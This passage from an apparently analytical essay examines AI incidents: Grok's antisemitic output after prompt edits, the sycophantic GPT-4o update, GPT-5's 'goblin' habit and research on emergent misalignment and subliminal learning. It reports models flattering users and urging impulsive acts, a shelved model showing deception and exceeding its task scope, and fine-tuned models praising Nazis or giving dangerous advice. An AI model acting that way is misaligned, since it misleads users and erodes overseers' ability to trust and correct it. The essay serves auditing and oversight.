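Outsiders first blamed an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated, which xAI had added to its published prompt on the weekend before the incident. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to that instruction, which xAI removed on 8 July. xAI later blamed a separate set of instructions, as Lawler pointed out in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*. The two changes were made a day or two apart, and xAI removed the published instruction on the same day that it switched off the bot, so outsiders could not tell from the dates alone which change was responsible.

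On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. This might have tested the effect of the published line, but xAI had rewritten the surrounding code in the meantime.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending people who are politically correct had never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. The line may have been older than the repository, or in code that xAI didn't publish. Either way, anyone who relied on the repository on 8 July had the wrong prompt.

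Some evidence supports xAI's claim that the instructions were old. According to Fortune (2025), a version of the prompt from two months earlier had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the restored block contained nearly the same warning. xAI also gave a start time, a duration, exact wording and a mechanism, all of which an investigator with access to its logs could check. Its explanation of the May incident included a start time but no wording.

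Some critics suspected Musk of making the May edit. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted that Musk had shared a misleading post about murdered white farmers the day before, and that Grok had contradicted it. Somebody changed the prompt in the early afternoon, Qatar time, when Musk was about to land there. The article acknowledges that there is no proof and that employees might have acted on their own to please him. Logs of who had access to the prompt could settle the question, but xAI has not published any.

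After the July incident, a group of House members asked why they shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in Grok's training data and weights. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied in August that the company had changed no parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and called the incident "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. Her reply addressed whether the model had changed, which is a narrower question than the House members asked. Unchanged weights can't explain why Grok behaved differently on 8 July from the week before, but they may explain why three fairly mild instructions had such an extreme effect. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the prompt changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content from its training data. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts",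 which sounds more like a weakness of the model than of the code around it.

### What a public prompt history proves

A well-kept prompt history lets outsiders see what changed and when. Grok 4, released the day after the bot went offline, searched the web when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit. xAI later added the words "even when asked", and that edit was public too. Journalists can also match dated prompts to changes in Grok's answers. In an analysis by The New York Times, summarised by The Decoder, Grok answered on 8 July that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July, under new instructions, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.

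Such a history is good evidence of what xAI published and when. It can't show whether xAI's servers were using the text or when they started. The account that uploaded an edit may not belong to the person who requested the edit.

Even an accurate file may not contain the whole prompt, because the files are templates that other software completes for each conversation. In the Grok 3 template that AI Futures Project quotes, a sentence about web search appears only if search is on, and a passage about memory appears only if memory is on. Those two on/off settings allow four different prompts, and ten would allow 1,024. An auditor therefore needs the value of each setting as well as the template. July's instructions reached the model through other code.

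A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its prompt. The Decoder reported that in tests in April, after xAI had removed the February instruction, Grok still avoided its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The weights or some other control may have been responsible. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

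The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary corporate law would deter a company from publishing a false prompt, because regulators, investors and journalists punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. It also recommends protection for whistleblowers. These measures may deter deliberate deception, but an accident like July's can make a published prompt inaccurate without anyone lying.

### Approving what reaches the model

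Willison suggested that xAI's repository should update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt, since manual publication was inadequate. Copying the prompt file automatically would prevent delays and omissions, but to catch July's fault, xAI would have had to compare the text that reached the model with the text it had approved.

One way to do this is to have a second person approve every change to the prompt and to the code that assembles it. The serving software then computes a hash of the fixed part of each assembled prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. If the hash isn't on the approved list, the software blocks the reply and alerts someone. On 7 July, the 11 extra instructions would have produced an unapproved hash with the first reply. However, someone who can bypass a review may also be able to edit the list, and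 outsiders can't rely on the check unless they can verify cryptographically what is running. The company would still have a record of the exact instructions behind each answer.

Customers have reason to ask for such controls. Days after the July incident, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract to use a version of Grok. House Democrats then asked whether Musk could alter the government's version on his own, what would prevent unauthorised changes, and whether the department had audited it, according to Jewish Insider. The members of Congress who wrote to xAI on 21 July had asked which checks the company had added after May. Lim's letter was a reply to a different group. It mentioned new pre-release tests, but the passages that Jewish Insider quotes don't explain who must approve a prompt.

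### The records in 2026

xAI has not kept the public history current. On xAI's GitHub page in September 2026, the prompt repository's last update was dated 18 November 2025, while three of the company's other repositories had updates dated 10 September 2026. It is possible that no prompt changed for ten months, but more likely that xAI stopped publishing the changes.

The gap already mattered in January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children. Grok's public replies described urgent fixes, but the published safety guidelines were two months old, according to Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. Readers couldn't tell whether xAI had fixed nothing or had made fixes it didn't publish.

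Few other companies publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight companies and credited only Anthropic and xAI with disclosing theirs. It found no disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes. The log doesn't cover the API, and the published prompts have left out descriptions of the model's tools. xAI's repository does include text that the company places ahead of API customers' own prompts. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for AI providers are asked to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that copy can be out of date as soon as the prompt is edited.

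In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. This extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Grok's images were the immediate reason, but a Commission spokesman also mentioned its antisemitic output, as VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* reports. Access logs and internal messages could identify who edited the prompt on 14 May 2025 and how the edit got past review. The order can only protect records that still existed when it took effect, and it doesn't require X to make any of them public.

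## A new checkpoint under an old name: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

xAI blamed Grok's instructions for both incidents and said the weights had stayed the same. Three weeks before the May incident, OpenAI had changed a model's weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it put a new checkpoint behind the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the checkpoint within days. Its account of the episode, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how the update got through four kinds of checks.

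This fault is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance through answers that exploit the quirks of the people who rate them. OpenAI said that the updated model, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company reported in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

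### How the update changed what training rewarded

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into a single model and then evaluated it. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The signals and their weights determine which answers the model learns to give.

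The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (a feature that carries details from one conversation into the next) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

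An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's café. A candid answer lists the risks, while a flattering one praises the user's courage. The total reward for an answer is

R = main + 0.3 × thumbs + 0.2 × memory

where "memory" scores how well the answer fits what the system has stored about the user. The candid answer scores 0.80 on the main signal, 0.4 on thumbs and 0.5 on memory. The flattering answer scores 0.60, 0.9 and 0.9.

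A common form of reinforcement learning also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, with a strength β. If the two answers start out equally likely, the ideal result of this training is

P(flattering) = 1 / (1 + exp((R_candid − R_flattering) / β))

With β = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Rewards in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer | How often the model flatters |
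|---|---|---|---|
| Main only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Main and thumbs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 27% |
| Main and memory | 0.90 | 0.78 | 8% |
| All three | 1.02 | 1.05 | 65% |

The candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one when either new reward is added alone, but not when both are added. The main signal keeps the same weight throughout and favours the candid answer by 0.20, while the two new rewards together favour the flattering one by 0.23. An engineer who tested each change separately would find that the model was still candid most of the time.

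OpenAI did not publish the reward signals or weights it used. It was less sure about the role of memory than about that of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that such effects are very hard to test for, because testers would have to invent stored histories for every kind of user.

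Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, suspects that OpenAI trained a second model to predict thumbs-up clicks and that the resulting reward was too easy to exploit. Lambert's post also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. With ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, the same person does both.

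### The checks before launch

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made that research part of the process.

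Experts at OpenAI also tested the model by talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, and their main concern was the change in its tone and style. The testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model and questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They largely left out cases where the model gave an ordinary user too much encouragement for a bad plan. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

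Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it, but the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to reward. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its advice has improved. A brief test also can't show how months of agreement from a model affect a user. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

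OpenAI trusted good metrics over a few testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, considers it the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert is more forgiving, and estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to look at before release. Lambert adds that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure.

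It would also help to know how often OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happened often, a rule blocking every update that made testers uneasy would have stopped many good ones.

But unease is a good reason to write a new test, and this one could have been small. Suppose the old version flattered users in 10 per cent of requests for advice and the new one in 30 per cent. By the earlier formula for two separate sets of questions, a test with about 60 prompts per version would detect that difference four times in five. Someone would have had to define flattery first, but the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had a standard to start from.

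### Detection, stopgap and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Lambert estimates that the episode lasted about three and a half days, though anyone who got the update early on Thursday and lost it on Tuesday would have had it for longer.

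The change of prompt misled people about the cause of the model's sycophancy. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had "found an antidote". OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, but somebody had extracted both versions from ChatGPT, and Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI later said that the old phrase wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

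The old phrase may still have added to the effect of the new weights. An engineer could separate the two effects by running the same requests through all four combinations of old and new weights and prompts. OpenAI could have run this test, but outsiders had only the prompts. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes such a comparison.

The stopgap was also a configuration change, and it can hardly have gone through the full set of release checks between Sunday's decision and Sunday night. It added an instruction against flattery but left the new weights in use, so someone who tested ChatGPT on Monday morning would have underestimated the fault in them. Within a week, users had been given at least three configurations under one name: the old weights with the old prompt, the new weights with the old prompt, and the new weights with the new prompt. Because OpenAI moved users over in stages, the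 date of a conversation isn't always enough to tell which configuration produced it.

A rollback is slower than a prompt edit because it replaces the model itself. The company must have kept the old checkpoint and its settings. It needs enough computing capacity to load the old weights while the new ones are still in use, and any features it has added since then must work with the old model. Moving users in steps also takes time, but it limits the damage if something else breaks. OpenAI said only that the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

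The rollback also undid any improvements the update had made. Some effects of the withdrawn model may have outlasted it. When a user continued an old conversation, the earlier flattering replies would be part of the restored model's input, much as the thread Grok was replying to was part of its input. A rollback also does not remove a model's past answers from any data the company later uses for training.

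### What OpenAI told its users

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little. The new checkpoint had no official name of its own, so Lambert called it "GPT-4o-new". The update was arguably silent in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, even though many people noticed it.

One user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that nobody explained how the model changed from day to day and that a post on Twitter was not enough. Willison found the company's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

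The second statement describes a mechanism and a decision in useful detail, but an auditor could not use it to check either, because it gives no rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update and no identifier for either checkpoint. According to Lambert, a surprising number of well-respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees and blames an error in training and evaluation, partly because people who train model behaviour at several companies said they weren't concerned with keeping users hooked. Those people would be unlikely to admit such a concern if they had one, so OpenAI's internal records of why it added the thumbs signal would be better evidence.

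Outsiders can no longer test GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to #keep4o (2026), a campaign by users and developers. The campaign demanded that OpenAI restore access and publish the weights of the models it was removing. It also accused the company of silently sending users to a different "safety model", which would be a change of routing. Published weights would let researchers rerun old conversations, but to study the April incident they would need the checkpoint that OpenAI withdrew and that week's prompts.

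### What has changed since

In its second statement, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so on the basis of testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
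- let volunteers try some updates before launch
- announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and list their known limitations

Some evidence suggests that the checks have become broader. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent, and compared the model's behaviour with that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warning signs. Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer, while Sol's rate was 5 per cent. The 2025 list of checks included no such simulation. However, coding tasks would probably not reveal flattery in a personal conversation.

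The clearest evidence concerns the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but scrapped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

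In April 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception mostly tracked progress. Seventeen months later, bad results on deception helped to stop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, as the company had promised. But this time formal evaluations showed the fault. Holding back a model that scores well because a few testers think it feels wrong is harder, and we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would now do so. Astra was also a new model with a new name, which is bound to attract more scrutiny than a supposedly subtle update. OpenAI still updates models under existing names, as with GPT-5.5 Instant.

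## A habit that spread through training data: the GPT-5 "goblins"

OpenAI ended the GPT-4o episode by restoring an older checkpoint. A rollback works when the fault is in one set of weights, but a fault in the training data can come back in the next model. From late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

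### Tracing a word to a reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so the rise for "goblin" could have been from 4 to 11 mentions in every 100,000 answers, or from 4 to 11 in every 100. The company says the level didn't look especially alarming at the time.

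The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared users with different settings. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so on average it used the word about 78 times as often per response as ChatGPT did without that setting. This was a strong lead, but the prompt itself could explain some of the difference, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

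OpenAI then looked at the reward signals in its reinforcement learning. It used Codex to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because the words might otherwise have turned up mainly in tasks where every answer scores well. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

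OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the advantage. The smallest audit that could produce 76.2 per cent is 16 datasets out of 21. A fair coin tossed 21 times would give at least 16 heads about 1.3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The word itself may not have caused the higher scores, because answers with goblins in them may also have been more playful in other ways. Engineers could check this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answer, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

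The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in each case, which suggests that training under the Nerdy prompt had also changed behaviour without it. The company then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing either word. It also found that references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal tics, but that most references to frogs were legitimate.

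### How the habit reached the next model

According to OpenAI, the reward favoured a playful style, and some high-scoring answers happened to mention a creature. Reinforcement learning made the model produce more of these answers. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made models trained on them more likely to mention creatures, even without the Nerdy prompt or its reward.

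Reusing a model's answers as training data passes a habit on, but the reward in this loop makes it grow, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers contain "goblin", and that a selection step keeps those answers twice as often as others. About 2 per cent of the resulting training examples will contain the word. If the next model copies that proportion and the same selection follows, the share reaches 3.9 per cent after two rounds and 24 per cent after five. If selection is neutral, the share stays at 1 per cent.

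*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested loops of this kind with seven traits, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism. The researchers trained each model on text written by its predecessor. Under supervised training, the trait usually held steady or faded. In one set of 270 runs, in which the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 amplified the trait, and amplification generally made the text less coherent. Traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training the same weights to prefer the latest model's answers, but this growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original weights each time. The models were much smaller than OpenAI's, but the results suggest that reusing answers would probably not have made the goblins more common without a reward or some other selection in their favour.

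A controlled experiment has also produced this kind of spread from one personality to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models to include the word "Goblin" in every answer. They trained each copy with one of 15 system prompts, then tested it with the others too. The word spread widely to other prompts after training with "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed largely confined to the training prompt when that prompt was one of some more unusual ones.

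Across four behaviours, including the goblins, the behaviour spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default and confinement to the training prompt was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. With a "playful" prompt, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average elsewhere. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, in which Nerdy responses still had far more goblins than others, even though both rates had grown in similar proportion. However, Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment can't show how much of the spread in ChatGPT came from the original reward and how much from reused answers.

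### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking used the words less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, still used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy setting.

Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the line appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had published on GitHub. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI was using a prompt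 to mask a fault in the weights. But this time it also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders could compare the two configurations.

The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site where people compare models, independently confirmed the increase by plotting creature words in answers from successive GPT models. Arena had not added an instruction against gremlins, so its traffic showed how GPT-5.5 behaved without OpenAI's patch.

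A quick test could miss the habit. The forum post's author spent about an hour putting short questions to five GPT-5 models, usually ten times each. Asked through the API for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. In five tries in the ChatGPT app, it answered "gorilla" three times, "giraffe" once and "gecko" once. It also didn't mention goblins in any of ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against the idea that training with rewards had caused the goblins, the explanation OpenAI's investigation supported. But ten answers have only a 5 per cent chance of showing a habit that appears in one answer out of 200, and one-word answers leave no room for metaphors.

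Even so, a word is about the easiest thing to trace. A simple search can count it in millions of answers, in the outputs that earned high rewards and in the training data, though someone still has to read the answers that mention frogs to see whether the word belongs there. A change in judgement can't be searched for in this way. Suppose the invented lender's model becomes slightly more likely to decline people with career breaks. Someone has to suspect the change, write pairs of applications that differ only in the break, and run enough of them to rule out chance. Searching the training data for "career break" may then find nothing, because the examples responsible may have no obvious connection with loans.

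### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version of this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. There is no single agreed test for misalignment, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) counts answers as misaligned if they show an intent to harm or control people, or promote illegal or unethical acts.

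The best-known rate, 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary questions.

Betley's team used two controls. They fine-tuned one copy on secure code, and it didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. They fine-tuned another on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, and it also behaved normally in the original tests. This suggests that the effect depended on the apparent intent behind the code, but that interpretation is now less certain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a later study in which the educational version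 was clearly worse than the original model, and in its own experiment the misalignment rates didn't distinguish the educational version from the insecure one.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not cause it. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, so someone skimming the training data could miss the more harmful examples. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of fine-tuning on written examples.

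The effect doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned both times. In one test, models completed a sentence about being betrayed by someone they trusted. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described tracking the person down with a gun. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that insecure code reduced alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models.

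The amount of training matters too. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the insecure-code task after eight of about 40 training steps, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect wider misalignment. Seven training runs produced wider misalignment, and stopping early would have avoided it in five of them while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. They couldn't inspect intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of its misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

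Training on harmless examples can appear to remove misalignment, but the result depends on the test questions. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on as many as 10,000 harmless examples. The models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

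Mixing good and bad data has a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time without a cue, but 22.3 per cent of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset also became misaligned when the test prompt resembled its training prompts.

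The cue can also be an everyday topic instead of code. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. An auditor who didn't know about the fish recipes would have little reason to test prompts about fishing.

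*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models on eight kinds of bad behaviour and finds that models with the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions can show different mixes of these behaviours. An update could therefore change the kind of harm without changing the overall misalignment score.

### A preference that passed through numbers

A careful reader could have found something wrong with the examples in those experiments. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data that contains no visible trace of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, later appeared in Nature.

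*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which uses a "teacher" model and a "student" model, usually two copies of the same original. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for instance with a system prompt saying it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format, then fine-tune the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before. Researchers can rule out a general effect of training on number lists by comparing this student with one trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

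In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, a preference for cats slightly changes the weights that also produce the teacher's numbers. Training a student with the same starting weights to imitate those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so the student picks up some of the preference. In their experiments, the effect mostly failed when teacher and student started from different weights.

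Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. One Qwen model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time before training. After training, the rate was 50.4 per cent at rank 32 but only 22.0 per cent at rank 256. The rate fell to 12.9 per cent when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, so they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA.

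Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect in Pythia, a small model, while updating all its weights. They also transferred preferences between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did.

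| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase among successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

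This is good evidence against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share their starting weights. But the transfer between unrelated models was typically tiny, and Tang and colleagues had to try many training settings to find it. A company that trains a new version of a model on an older version's answers has more reason to worry than one that trains on a competitor's answers.

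The effect doesn't require numbers either. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026), a teacher model paraphrased ordinary text, and heavy filtering removed anything related to its favourite animal. Two of five preferences still passed strongly to the student, though the paper couldn't completely rule out subtle differences in meaning.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student started as a fresh copy of the same Qwen model and was trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6 per cent and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. The team ran three such chains and chose two of the teachers because their output passed the filter unusually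 often, so a typical teacher might pass on the preference less well.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. Yet measurements inside the models still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers on every test question. Adding one student's internal shift to the original model made it mention owls even without the system prompt. Testing only the students' answers without the system prompt would therefore have missed the preference.

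### What a record of training data can tell an auditor

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it still had the model's training answers, their scores and the examples for GPT-5.5. A useful provenance record would include those, along with the model and prompt that generated each set of examples, the filters, the starting checkpoint and the training settings. An auditor who finds a fault in one model can then list the later models that learned from its answers. GPT-5.5 would have been on that list as soon as OpenAI identified the reward, even if nobody had noticed goblins in its answers.

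Predicting behaviour from the data is much harder, because even good examples can have bad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Pre-training data may also be part of the cause. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced internal features that drive misalignment to stories about villains and domination among a million web documents from a pre-training collection. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has no record of its pre-training data.

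Statistical methods can estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on number data. In one model, the 30 per cent of examples that the best method ranked highest were enough to reproduce the full preference for dogs. The same method was less successful with elephants, and on another model its rankings of whole examples were mostly no better than chance. A different technique worked better on individual numbers, but it requires extra teacher models with other preferences for comparison, which an investigator would rarely have.

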